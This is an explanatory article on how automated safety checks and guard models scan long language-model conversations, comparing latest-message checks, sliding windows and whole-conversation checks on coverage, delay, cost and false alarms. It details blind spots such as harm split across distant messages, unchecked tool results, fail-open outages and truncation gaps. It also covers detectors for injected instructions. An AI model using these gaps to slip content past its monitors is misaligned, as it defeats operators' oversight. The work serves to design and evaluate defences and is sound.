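# Scanning only part of a long conversation: coverage, delay and cost in safety checks on language models

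## How a safety check reads a conversation

Companies that build products on large language models often run automated safety checks beside the model. A safety check reads text from a conversation and estimates whether it is harmful. The product then answers, refuses, hands the request to a different model or alerts a person. Many checks are themselves language models, called guard models, which are separate from the main model, usually smaller, and label text as safe or unsafe. A long conversation can run to the length of a novel, and rereading it all at every new message takes time and money, so many checks read only the newest message or a recent stretch. Designers disagree about how much a check should read.

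### Tokens, exchanges and the growing history

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. *Context Windows Aren't Memory* gives a rule of thumb of roughly one word, or three to four characters, per token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. According to OpenAI's guide to conversation state, that limit covers the input, the answer and any reasoning tokens the model uses to plan the answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for models such as Claude Fable 5 and 200,000 for others such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

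Developers' guides use "turn" sometimes for a single message and sometimes for a user message with the model's reply. "Exchange" is the clearer word for the pair.

In the basic interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, the model keeps nothing between requests, so the application sends the entire history again with each new message. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and the next request takes 30, because it includes the greeting and the model's "Hello!" as well as the new question. Both companies also offer a mode in which the server stores the conversation and the developer sends only what is new (Anthropic's is in beta), but OpenAI still bills for every earlier input token in the conversation.

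As a conversation continues, the history grows while each new exchange stays about the same size. If all exchanges are equally long, the newest one makes up a tenth of the conversation at exchange 10 and a fortieth at exchange 40. Some products shorten the history when it nears the model's context limit. Anthropic offers compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a summary, and chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages. After compaction, a check that reads only what the model reads gets the summary instead of the original words.

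### From text to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out a pattern that several later guard models follow. The guard receives one block of text with four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each, an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line. Since the categories are part of the input, an operator can change the policy without retraining the guard. Each verdict is a single token, and a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, so the operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1.

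OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category of harm, and a confidence score for each category. The service documented in Inworld's *Moderation* returns fields with the same names, but its scores are always 0 or 1 because the underlying classifier produces labels, not probabilities. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", which a strict mode counts as unsafe and a loose mode counts as safe. Neither mode is better on every dataset, because the people who label the data draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a public set of labelled prompts, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on another set, ToxicChat. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items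 caught with the share of flags that are correct.

When a check gives a graded score, the operator needs to set a threshold above which the check flags a conversation. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores an email 0.75. Whether the email goes to the spam folder depends on the threshold. Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between the detection rate (the share of harmful conversations that the check flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless ones that it flags).

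Suppose a check scores nine conversations. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the check flags three of the four harmful conversations and one of the five harmless ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but detection falls to 50%. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 40%.

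AUC, short for "area under the curve", evaluates the scores without a threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a harmful conversation) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The nine conversations form 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The harmful one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85.

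Google recommends AUC for comparing models on data that are roughly balanced between the two classes, but in real traffic harmful conversations are much rarer than harmless ones. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve flags are mistakes. This is why operators insist on very low false-positive rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set the thresholds so that a check flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a trial on production traffic, their final system flagged 0.05%, against 0.38% for the previous generation. A flag rate includes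 correct flags, but it is close to the false-positive rate when harmful conversations are as rare as in the example above. Two checks with the same AUC can differ considerably in how many harmful conversations they catch at such low false-positive rates, so AUC alone doesn't show how well a check would perform under that limit.

### Four separate choices

The phrase "a check on the full conversation" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify four things a designer has to decide: which text the check reads, which part of that text the verdict is about, when the check runs, and what happens after a flag.

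The scanned text is everything the check reads, and the judged text is the part it must give a verdict on, which may be much smaller. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has room for a conversation but limits the assessment to "ONLY THE LAST" message from one of the two sides, and the guard prompts in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) carry the same instruction. Qwen3Guard takes the dialogue as context and classifies the user's latest query or the assistant's response. *SentGuard* (2026) uses a stricter template, which instructs the guard to read the user's query and the unfinished reply but judge only the reply. These are all latest-message checks, meaning that the judged text is only the newest message, however much context comes with it.

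A guard told to judge one part of a conversation may still base its score on other parts that were included only to help it interpret that one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a test of a guard that was meant to score the model's replies. After training on conventionally structured data, the guard had learned to score the prompt instead, and it handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies correctly.

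A safety check can also scan less text than a developer selects. Inworld lets developers choose the last message (the default), the last N messages or all messages. Whatever they choose, the service classifies only about 3 KB of the conversation (roughly 750 to 1,000 tokens, at three to four characters per token), taken from the first message and the most recent turns. It then returns a normal verdict with no sign that it skipped the rest. Inworld documents the limit and advises developers to split long content into chunks, but a developer who had seen only the "all" setting would reasonably expect the service to scan the whole conversation.

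*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) measures the timing of a check by k, the number of tokens of the reply that the guard has read. At k = 0 the guard has only the prompt, and when k equals the full length of the reply it has the complete exchange. In between, a monitor can score the partial reply at a series of checkpoints. Timing matters because the same malicious prompt leads to a harmless exchange if the model refuses and a harmful one if it complies, and a guard that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

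Working systems run their checks at different stages. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads the prompt before the main model gets it. Its successor scores each token of the reply, so the product can cut the reply off midway. This scoring takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 chip handles 64 replies at once. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier checks both prompt and reply. It assesses the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the reply is complete, even if the product is already showing the reply to the user piece by piece.

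An inline check is one that can hold back an answer. An offline check reads the conversation afterwards and can affect only what happens next, such as a review of the user's account. Delay matters much more for inline checks, so Inworld recommends reading the last message in live chat and keeping the wider settings for audits that can wait.

*HaloGuard 1.0* lets the application decide what to do with a flagged prompt. The application may allow the prompt, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. OpenAI also tells developers to treat its scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block, because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself trigger a flag. SentGuard's output can support milder interventions than blocking, such as restricting the rest of a reply to general safety information.

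Routing means choosing, after a check, which model answers, if any, and a fallback is the substitute model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a flagged request may go to a less capable model or be refused, depending on the model and the category of harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request to Claude Opus 5 that is flagged for offensive cybersecurity can move to Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright. The same page states that the checks review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a much earlier request can still affect which model answers a new question.

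These choices can be combined in any way. For example, one check may scan the whole history, judge only the newest message, run before the answer and take no action beyond writing to a log.

### One conversation, read four ways

Suppose a conversation has just finished its 40th exchange. Each exchange is 1,500 tokens long, so the whole conversation is 60,000 tokens and fits easily into a 200,000-token context window. It might be a long working session on a program or a report. The only passage that would worry a reviewer is in exchange 12.

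In a 40-exchange conversation, a latest-message check that reads its message alone covers only part of exchange 40. A recent window is a fixed length of text that ends at the newest message; a window of 6,000 tokens holds exchanges 37 to 40. A sliding scan covers the whole conversation in overlapping windows and combines their scores, for example by taking the highest. The stride is the distance between the starts of successive windows. With windows of 6,000 tokens and a stride of 3,000 tokens, the first window holds exchanges 1 to 4, the second holds 3 to 6, and the nineteenth and last holds 37 to 40. A whole-conversation check reads the full history as one input and gives one verdict.

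| Check at exchange 40 | Scanned text | Judged text | Exchange 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, read alone | under 1,500 tokens | the newest message | unread |
| Latest message, with full context | up to 60,000 tokens | the newest message | read as context only |
| Recent window of 6,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens, a tenth of the whole | the window | unread |
| Sliding scan, stride 3,000 | all 60,000 tokens, in 19 windows | each window in turn | a quarter of the text in two windows |
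| Whole conversation | all 60,000 tokens, as one input | the whole | 2.5% of the input |

The sliding scan reads nearly everything twice, so it processes 114,000 tokens unless it has kept the older windows' scores from earlier turns. It also gives exchange 12 far more weight than the whole-conversation check does, because it reads the passage alongside 4,500 tokens of other text instead of 58,500. But no window contains both exchange 12 and exchange 35, so if the passage is worrying only in light of something the user wrote much later, no single score reflects the connection.

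A check that does not read an earlier exchange when it runs at exchange 40 may already have read it. For example, a latest-message check that runs on every message read exchange 12 when it was new. It did so without the 28 exchanges that followed and, if it reads each message alone, without the 11 before it.

Designers who favour the latest-message check think each turn's check should judge the newest message, using earlier text as context at most. Others want a sliding scan, so that every passage is read closely wherever it appears. A third group wants the check to judge the conversation as a whole, because harm can lie in how its parts connect. The dispute is about four questions: whether reading more improves detection in practice, how much cost and delay the extra reading adds, which part of the conversation should decide what happens to the next request, and how much harm the unread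 part can contain.

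## The case for checking only the latest message

If a chat product has checked every message on arrival, rechecking the old ones one by one would add little, because a guard model given the same text and policy should give the same score. A second check can find something new only if the first skipped part of the text, the operator has since changed the check, or a later message changes how an earlier one should be read. Designers who favour checking only the latest message think they can handle these cases without rereading the whole conversation at every turn.

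In the 40-exchange conversation described above, a check that reads only the latest exchange processes 60,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the full history each time processes 1.23 million, about 20 times as many, unless it can reuse earlier work. When the check reads only the latest exchange, the user also waits no longer for it at exchange 40 than at exchange 1.

A verdict on one message is also easier to act on. Inworld lets a developer check several messages together, but its *Create chat moderation* specifies a single aggregated result for them, so a flag doesn't identify the message that caused it. The default setting checks only the last message, so any flag must refer to that one.

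When a check reads the full history, a blocked message that stays there can also trigger the check again on every later request. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, works around this by overwriting the blocked user message when it runs with Amazon's guardrail service. A check that reads only the latest message doesn't need this workaround. Some experimental evidence also supports reading less. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector against harmless conversations from real traffic and found that it performed best when it scored one user message at a time.

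### The message alone, or the message in context

Some latest-message checks read only that message, while others also read earlier messages to help interpret it. Inworld's default reads only the latest message. OpenAI's moderation endpoint classifies whatever text or image the developer submits, so if a product submits only each new message, the endpoint checks it without the earlier ones. OpenAI can also return moderation scores with a generated reply, giving one result for the model's input and one for its output.

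Amazon's guardrail service lets developers mark which passages to assess. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, once any passage is marked, the guardrail skips the unmarked text, with some exceptions such as certain word filters. AWS suggests using this to assess only the most recent message. In its example, a user asks for two pop songs and then for two heavy metal songs, and only the second request is marked. Strands Agents has an option that marks the latest user message automatically. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar experimental setting in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different providers' models.

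Not everyone considers this a sensible default. Abhisekmazumdar, a contributor to the website software Drupal, filed a bug report titled *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* because two safety plugins checked only the last message even though they received the full history.

Mistral AI, a French model developer, trained its moderation model to classify the last message of a conversation in the context of the conversation. The company's *mistral moderation* explains that whether content is undesirable depends heavily on its context. For example, "How do I kill it?" is a routine question after a message about a frozen computer program but an alarming one after a complaint about a neighbour's dog. Context can therefore prevent false alarms as well as missed harm.

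Mistral wrote this about its first moderation model, which it deprecated in March 2026. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* still lists separate endpoints for raw text and for conversations, which now use a successor model. *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) reports that the successor has a context window of 128,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the 40-exchange conversation.

Llama Guard also judges the last message in context. But Meta's prompt for the first version covered the user's or the model's messages without singling one out. The prompt for Llama Guard 2 restricted the assessment to the last message, and Llama Guard 4 keeps that restriction. In Meta's example for Llama Guard 4, the conversation has an exchange about the colour of an apple, then one about the colour of the sky. The guard reads both but assesses only the answer about the sky. Meta also tells developers to include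 the user's message when the guard assesses a reply, because it provides important context, and to leave the reply out when the guard assesses the user's message.

### The argument from earlier checks

The argument for not rereading earlier messages has the form of a mathematical induction. The first message must pass the check before it enters the history. If every message in the history has passed, and the next one must pass before it is added, then every message in the longer history has passed too. The check therefore needs to read only the newest message.

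For the second step, OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to the company's Guardrails library for developers, instructs them to add messages to the history only after they pass the guardrails. Otherwise, a blocked message stays in the history and goes to the model again on every later turn.

The argument for checking only the latest message depends on two premises. The first is that all the text in the history has already been through the same check. The second is that harm is visible in single messages. Otherwise, a conversation could be harmful as a whole even if every message in it had passed. Both premises fail in ordinary use.

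### Text that never went through the check

Anthropic lets developers write the earlier assistant messages in the history they send, instead of using Claude's own. This is useful for continuing a conversation that began with another model, or for showing the model sample answers. But the model provider's first check of a conversation may then come at exchange 40. If that check reads only the latest message, it will miss all the earlier text, which the provider has never checked.

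A company that runs the check inside its own chat product and keeps the history on its own servers is better placed to check only the latest message, because it controls what enters the history. Storage by the model provider helps only until it expires. Anthropic's stored threads expire five minutes after the last request, so an application that resumes a conversation after that has to supply the history again.

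Long documents can make the first premise false even when messages arrive one at a time. If a user pastes a 30 KB report into a product that relies on Inworld's service, and the developer hasn't split it into chunks, the 3 KB limit leaves about nine-tenths of it unchecked. By the next turn, the whole report is part of the history that is assumed to have been checked.

When an agent searches the web or opens a file, text that no user typed enters the history as a tool result. AWS's guardrail evaluates neither tool results nor the arguments that the model writes when it calls a tool. OpenAI's inline moderation covers both when they appear in the conversation's content, but not tool names or descriptions. LiteLLM's guardrails also check attachments inside tool results, but a setting that limits the scan to the latest message also limits the attachment check to that message. An operator therefore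 needs to know which kinds of content a check covers as well as which messages it covers.

An application can also change the history after the check has passed it. If it edits a message from exchange 12 during exchange 40, a latest-message check never reads the new text, because that text was never the latest message. Restarting the conversation from the edited message avoids this problem. Compaction causes a similar problem, because the summary is also new text.

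Sometimes the check doesn't run. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library treats a guardrail that fails to execute as one that found nothing, and the conversation continues. A strict mode raises an error instead. Mistral lets developers block a request when the moderation service fails. Without settings like these, a brief outage can let unchecked messages into the history, and a check that reads only the latest message won't scan them later.

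Finally, the check itself may change during a conversation. OpenAI and Mistral both warn that they keep improving their moderation models and that developers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate their policies. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411*, that model's successor has separate "dangerous" and "criminal" categories in place of a combined one, and a new category for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around a model's safety rules. If a conversation began under the old model and continues under the new one, its early messages have never had a jailbreaking score. Similarly, if the operator lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 halfway through, an earlier message that scored 0.6 would now fail, but nobody applies the new threshold to it.

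These failures are common, but better record-keeping could fix most of them. An application could record which text has passed and under which version of the check, then scan in full anything without a valid record. A 60,000-token history that arrives all at once would need one full scan, after which the check could go back to reading only new text. A provider whose clients resend the history each time would also need to recognise text it had already checked, for instance by storing a short digital fingerprint of each message. This seems like little work compared with rereading the whole conversation at every turn.

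### Harm that no single message shows

Record-keeping cannot fix the second premise. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, contains harmful tasks divided into steps that look harmless individually. The researchers gave guard models the first step alone, then the first two together, and so on. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. Llama Guard 3, which had the highest detection rate when given all the steps, flagged 4.11% of tasks with one step, 11.61% with two, 22.04% with three and 27.03% with the complete set. These are detection rates only, so part of the increase could come from a general tendency to flag longer inputs. Still, if the later steps look as harmless as the first, checking each message alone would miss most of these tasks.

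*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes the same difficulty in image generation, where a user builds a story over several requests and the hateful meaning lies in the sequence. It concludes that a provider should keep the user's inputs in order and evaluate their combined meaning before generating each new image.

Defenders of the latest-message check can reasonably reply that the last part of any harmful combination of messages is the newest message when it arrives. If the guard judges that message in the context of everything before it, its input includes the whole combination. The induction then uses a stronger condition, that each message was acceptable given all the messages before it and not just on its own.

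*TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3 to assess the last message in light of how the user's requests are evolving and what they are building toward. The guard is instructed to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harmful content. It runs after each reply and replaces any reply it flags with a generic refusal.

The reply works in principle, but it gives up much of the advantage of checking only the latest message. The guard reads the full history again, so each check takes more computation as the conversation grows. The verdict applies to one message but may depend on many, so a reviewer who looks only at the flagged message may find nothing wrong with it. With instructions like those in *TRACE*, the check comes close to judging the conversation as a whole.

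The guard also has to use its context well. Even when given every step, Llama Guard 3 missed almost three-quarters of the *AgentHazard* tasks. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* tests a check that reads the conversation history to detect gradual escalation. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the AUC was 0.928, but the check caught none of the harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the larger GPT-4.1, it caught all of them, but the median delay was about 3 seconds instead of 1.5. The harmless conversations in this benchmark were synthetic and only five turns long, so the larger model's near-perfect score may not carry over to long conversations with real users.

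To limit cost, many products cut the context short, which weakens the reply considerably. OpenAI's jailbreak check includes at most 10 turns by default, and a developer can reduce that to one. If a turn means a full exchange, exchange 21 is the last point at which the default check can read exchange 12. Suppose requests in exchanges 12 and 35 are harmful only in combination. The check passes both, because the second doesn't exist yet when it reads the first, and the first is out of range by the time it reads the second. A shortened context therefore repairs the second premise only when the parts of the harm are close enough together to fit inside it.

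In *AgentHazard*, Llama Guard 3 caught less than half as many tasks from the first two steps as from all of them. This gives only a rough idea of how much limited context could matter, because a check with limited context keeps the most recent steps rather than the first ones. A longer limit helps. Mistral's 128,000-token window would hold about 85 exchanges of 1,500 tokens, easily enough to include both exchanges 12 and 35, but a check that fills it reads about 85 times as much text per turn as one that reads only the newest exchange.

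## The case for scanning everything in overlapping windows

A guard that checks the newest message against 60,000 tokens of history can miss a short harmful passage among so much other text, even though the passage is in its input. A sliding scan also reads everything, but in smaller pieces. A 200-token passage is about 0.3% of a 60,000-token conversation, but about 5% of a 4,096-token window. Dilution is the weakening of a harmful passage's signal by the harmless text around it. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) give dilution as their reason for scoring documents window by window.

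Many guard models accept only one or two thousand tokens at a time, which is another reason to scan in windows. This reason is weaker now that Mistral's moderation model can take 128,000.

### How the scan works

The operator chooses a window length w and a stride s, both in tokens. The check then takes four steps:

1. It cuts the first window from the first w tokens of the conversation.
2. It moves the starting point forward by s tokens, cuts another window, and repeats this until a window reaches the end of the text.
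3. The guard scores each window separately.
4. The check takes the highest score and flags the conversation if that score passes the threshold.

Taking the highest score amounts to flagging the conversation if any window passes the threshold, which Sheta and colleagues compare to a logical OR.

If a conversation of L tokens is longer than one window, the first window leaves L − w tokens unread, and each further window extends the scan by s tokens. The number of windows is therefore (L − w)/s, rounded up, plus 1. With w = 4,096 and s = 2,048, a 10,000-token text has 5,904 tokens left after the first window. That is 2.9 strides, so the scan needs three more windows, or four in total. The 60,000-token conversation has 55,904 tokens left, which is 27.3 strides, so the scan needs 29 windows in total.

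A recent window of the same length would hold only the last 4,096 tokens. In the 40-exchange example, it would cover exchanges 39 and 40 and part of 38, and leave out 93% of the conversation.

A full scan adds less if the product has already checked the most recent window at every turn. Each check covers a window ending at the newest message, so by exchange 40 the checks together amount to a sliding scan that moves forward one exchange at a time. A full scan adds most when those checks have left gaps, such as when a conversation history arrives all at once or a user pastes a document longer than the window.

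### What the overlap guarantees

If windows did not overlap, a harmful passage could be split between two of them. With overlap, any continuous passage of up to w − s + 1 tokens lies entirely inside at least one window.

If overlapping windows of w tokens start every s tokens, any passage of up to w − s + 1 tokens fits entirely inside at least one window. The last window that starts at or before the passage starts at most s − 1 tokens before it, because the next window starts s tokens later. That leaves at least w − (s − 1) = w − s + 1 tokens of the window for the passage. A passage one token longer may not fit. If it begins one token before the next window starts, it runs one token past the end of the earlier window, and the next window misses its first token.

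With w = 4,096 and s = 2,048, any passage of up to 2,049 tokens, a little over one exchange in the example, fits entirely inside at least one window. A passage of 3,072 tokens does so from only about half of its possible starting positions, and one longer than 4,096 tokens never does. Setting s equal to w removes the overlap, and then only a single-token passage is guaranteed to fit.

*Progressive Temporal Window Widening* (2016), a paper on finding patterns in streams of data, proves nearly the same result for windows that overlap by half. It divides the stream into batches of length b and lets each window cover two neighbouring batches. An interval no longer than b lies either in one batch or across two neighbours, so some window contains it. The practical rule is to make windows twice as long as the longest pattern the scan needs to catch. (Counting in whole tokens adds the extra 1.)

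An operator can also use fewer windows and keep the same guarantee by making each window longer. With windows of 8,192 tokens and a stride of 6,144, any passage of up to 2,049 tokens still falls entirely within at least one window, and the example conversation takes 10 windows instead of 29. But a short harmful passage then makes up half as large a share of its window, which weakens the protection against dilution.

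A guard can sometimes detect a harmful passage without seeing all of it in one window. Szczepaniak and colleagues built DeFuse, a detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent retrieves. It uses 15-word windows with a stride of 5, so only passages of up to 11 words are certain to fit entirely within a window. The hidden instructions in their tests were about 20 words long, so a typical one didn't fit into any window. The researchers placed them at five different positions in 100-word stretches of email, with 500 documents for each position. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, DeFuse caught between 98.6% and 99.2% of them, with little difference between positions. This is good evidence that a sliding scan can work equally well wherever the harmful passage is, at least when part of the passage is enough to identify it.

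### HaloGuard's two passes

The company Astroware argues for a sliding scan in section 7.2 of its July 2026 technical report on its guard, HaloGuard 1.0. The simplest way to fit a long text into a guard is truncation, or cutting off one end. Astroware rejects this because cutting the beginning removes earlier context, cutting the end removes the newest content, and someone trying to avoid the check can exploit either gap. It also considers having a model summarise the text first, but objects that the summary might leave out a detail that matters for safety.

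The report's suggested stride is half the window length, such as 512 tokens for a window of 1,024. The stride isn't part of the model, so an operator can change it without retraining. A smaller stride gives more overlap and takes more computation.

Astroware's default settings are much more cautious. The documentation for the smaller version of the guard, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, gives a default window of 1,200 tokens, which is also the longest input the model accepts, and a default stride of 256. With those settings, any passage of up to 945 tokens appears whole in at least one window. The example conversation is divided into 231 windows, and the model reads most of the text four or five times. A complete exchange of 1,500 tokens still doesn't fit in any window.

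Astroware proposes running HaloGuard's sliding scan offline so that users don't have to wait for it. The inline check reads only one window. In the report's example, scanning a 10,000-token text takes about four runs of the guard instead of one. The scan is therefore mainly a monitoring tool in this design. If only the scan detects a passage, the user may already have the answer when the flag arrives.

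HaloGuard's hosted service classifies only the last user message when a developer sends it a list of chat messages, and it uses windows only if that message is too long. To scan the conversation history, the developer would need to join the messages into one text. The guard would then receive fragments that start mid-sentence and mix the user's words with the model's replies, although Astroware designed it to classify prompts and states that it doesn't read replies.

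Section 7.2 gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for the sliding scan. The benchmarks elsewhere in the report test individual prompts, and Astroware asks readers to treat the results as measurements of prompt-level moderation. Its claims for the sliding scan therefore rest on argument alone. The argument against truncation is sound, because a check can't flag text that it doesn't scan. But this doesn't show that the guard judges a fragment of a conversation as accurately as a complete prompt.

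### How false alarms add up

Each window gives the guard another chance to raise a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless window with probability a, and its mistakes in different windows are independent, then it flags none of the n windows in a harmless conversation with probability (1 − a)^n. Flagging any window is a false alarm for the whole conversation, so the conversation's false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − a)^n.

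At 0.1% per window, this gives about 2.9% over 29 windows and about 21% over the 231 windows that HaloGuard's default settings produce. If all million conversations in the earlier example were 60,000 tokens long, a rate of 2.9% would mean about 29,000 mistaken flags instead of 1,000, for the same 90 or so correct ones.

Astroware reports a 4.3% false-positive rate for HaloGuard on its benchmarks, at a threshold of 0.65. If HaloGuard wrongly flagged each window independently at that rate, it would flag 72% of harmless conversations with 29 windows. The real figure should be lower, because everyday conversation is probably easier to classify than benchmark prompts. But Astroware uses the same threshold however many windows the text has.

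To measure how false alarms build up, Szczepaniak and colleagues ran DeFuse on 500 harmless documents at each of seven lengths and flagged a document if any window scored above 0.5. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction for an error rate of 2% per window, a value chosen to fit the results.

| Words in document | Windows | False-positive rate, measured | Formula with a = 2% |
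|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 99.97% |

At 2,000 words, the detector flagged every harmless document, but its AUC was 0.998, so it still scored harmful documents above harmless ones almost every time. The highest of 398 harmless scores tends to be higher than the highest of two, so a fixed threshold produces more false positives as the number of scores grows.

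The same researchers checked whether the documents' subject matter could explain the false alarms. They set a threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on one collection of emails, then applied it to other kinds of text. With every document cut to 100 words, the rate stayed between 3.6% and 8.5% on all five collections. With documents at full length, the rate rose to 46.0% on Wikipedia articles, which had a median of 979 words, and 83.9% on government reports, which had a median of 6,690.

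Real windows are not independent. Neighbouring windows share text, so a phrase that causes an error in one will often cause an error in the next. All the windows in a conversation also have the same user and usually the same topic. A crime novelist's conversation might cause five false alarms, while a conversation about holiday plans causes none. When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer conversations than the formula predicts.

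With 29 windows and an average error rate of 0.1% per window, the false-positive rate per conversation could be as low as 0.1%, if the guard always flagged either all of a conversation's windows or none. It can't be higher than 29 times 0.1%, or 2.9%, however the errors are distributed. Independent errors would give a rate close to that maximum. The formula that assumes independence fits the DeFuse results well at 100 words and above, perhaps because the researchers cut their documents from a pool of emails, so a long document could contain several unrelated messages. Windows from one conversation probably have more in common.

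### Thresholds for whole conversations

An operator can run the complete scan on a large sample of harmless conversations, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only 0.1% of those scores exceed. This sets the false-positive rate per conversation and accounts for any dependence between windows, so the operator doesn't need to know how strong that dependence is.

The sample needs to match the length of the conversations the check will read. A single threshold for all lengths can give an acceptable average error rate even when most of the mistakes fall on people with long conversations. *TRACE* reports a similar pattern for two detectors that score a reply repeatedly as the model writes it. On one test set, most of the false positives came from the longest fifth of the harmless replies. Sheta and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold for length. Szczepaniak and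 colleagues do too, and they give a formula for the error rate to allow per window, which is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) for a target rate α per conversation and N windows. A target of 0.1% over 29 windows allows one mistake in about 29,000 windows. The formula assumes that mistakes in different windows are independent, so it is somewhat stricter than necessary when they cluster.

A stricter threshold will also miss more harm. A passage that scores 0.9 might be flagged in a short conversation but not in a long one. The loss was small for DeFuse, which caught 99.8% of harmful documents at 20 words and 96.8% at 2,000, using a threshold that produced no false alarms. But the researchers trained and tested it on hidden instructions from the same generator, which makes the task easier than recognising harm in varied conversations.

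Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, got much worse results with a range of existing detectors. They tested the detectors on malicious instructions hidden in academic papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They cut each text into segments and flagged the text if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced the share of hidden instructions that the detectors missed but substantially increased false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well. A better threshold can correct for the number of segments, but it can't help much when a detector gives harmful and harmless segments similar scores.

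Another way to limit false alarms is to act only on new windows. A mistaken flag on exchange 12 then affects the conversation around that exchange, not at every later turn. At exchange 40, the new text falls in the last two of the 29 windows, so a check that has stored the earlier scores needs to run the guard only twice. Sheta and colleagues end each window at a user message, so a product can score one new window whenever a user message arrives.

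This reduces how often one mistake can interrupt a user, but not the chance that the user gets at least one false alarm during the conversation, because the check still scores all 29 windows eventually. If the windows are at fixed positions, the check may score the last one several times as it fills up.

### Requests spread over a conversation

Astroware claims that the sliding scan also catches harmful requests spread across a long text so that each part looks safe. The scan can do this if the parts are close together. With windows of 4,096 tokens, the guard can read two related passages together only if they and everything between them fit into 4,096 tokens. The scan is guaranteed to put them in the same window only if that whole span fits into 2,049 tokens.

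Suppose again that a request in exchange 12 is harmful only in combination with one in exchange 35. The 22 exchanges between them contain 33,000 tokens, far more than a window can hold, so the guard scores each request without the other. If each looks harmless alone, the highest score will be low, and the scan will pass the conversation even though it has read every word. Astroware describes the problem as each region looking safe in isolation, which is how a sliding scan judges every window.

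Using longer windows isn't a good solution. Exchanges 12 to 35 take up 36,000 tokens. To guarantee that one window contains a whole passage of that length, windows that overlap by half would need to be about 72,000 tokens long, which is more than the whole conversation. The scan would then be a single check of the whole conversation, with the dilution that smaller windows were meant to avoid.

The operator could instead change how the scan combines its scores, for example by flagging a conversation when several windows are moderately suspicious, even if none passes the usual threshold. This could catch a request whose parts each look slightly wrong, but it might also flag a nurse who asks about overdoses over a long shift. And if each part looks entirely harmless on its own, no way of combining the scores will reveal the connection.

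## The case for judging the whole conversation at once

Suppose a user mentions in exchange 12 that a former partner has moved away and won't share the new address. In exchange 35, the same user asks which town a photograph shows. Both messages are ordinary on their own, but together they suggest that the user may be looking for someone who doesn't want to be found. A whole-conversation check covers both messages, but they are too far apart to fit in one 4,096-token window of a sliding scan or in a latest-message check that keeps ten exchanges of context.

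The order of messages can matter too. A question about how long a sedative lasts is routine from a patient before an operation, but alarming if the model has just refused to help the same user drug someone. A sliding scan scores each window separately and takes the highest score, which is the same whatever order the windows come in, so it can't take account of the order of messages too far apart to fit in one window.

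Early context can also make a later request less suspicious. For example, a user might say in exchange 1 that they are a nurse on a toxicology ward, then later ask about overdoses. The explanation could be false, but a check that skips exchange 1 can't take it into account.

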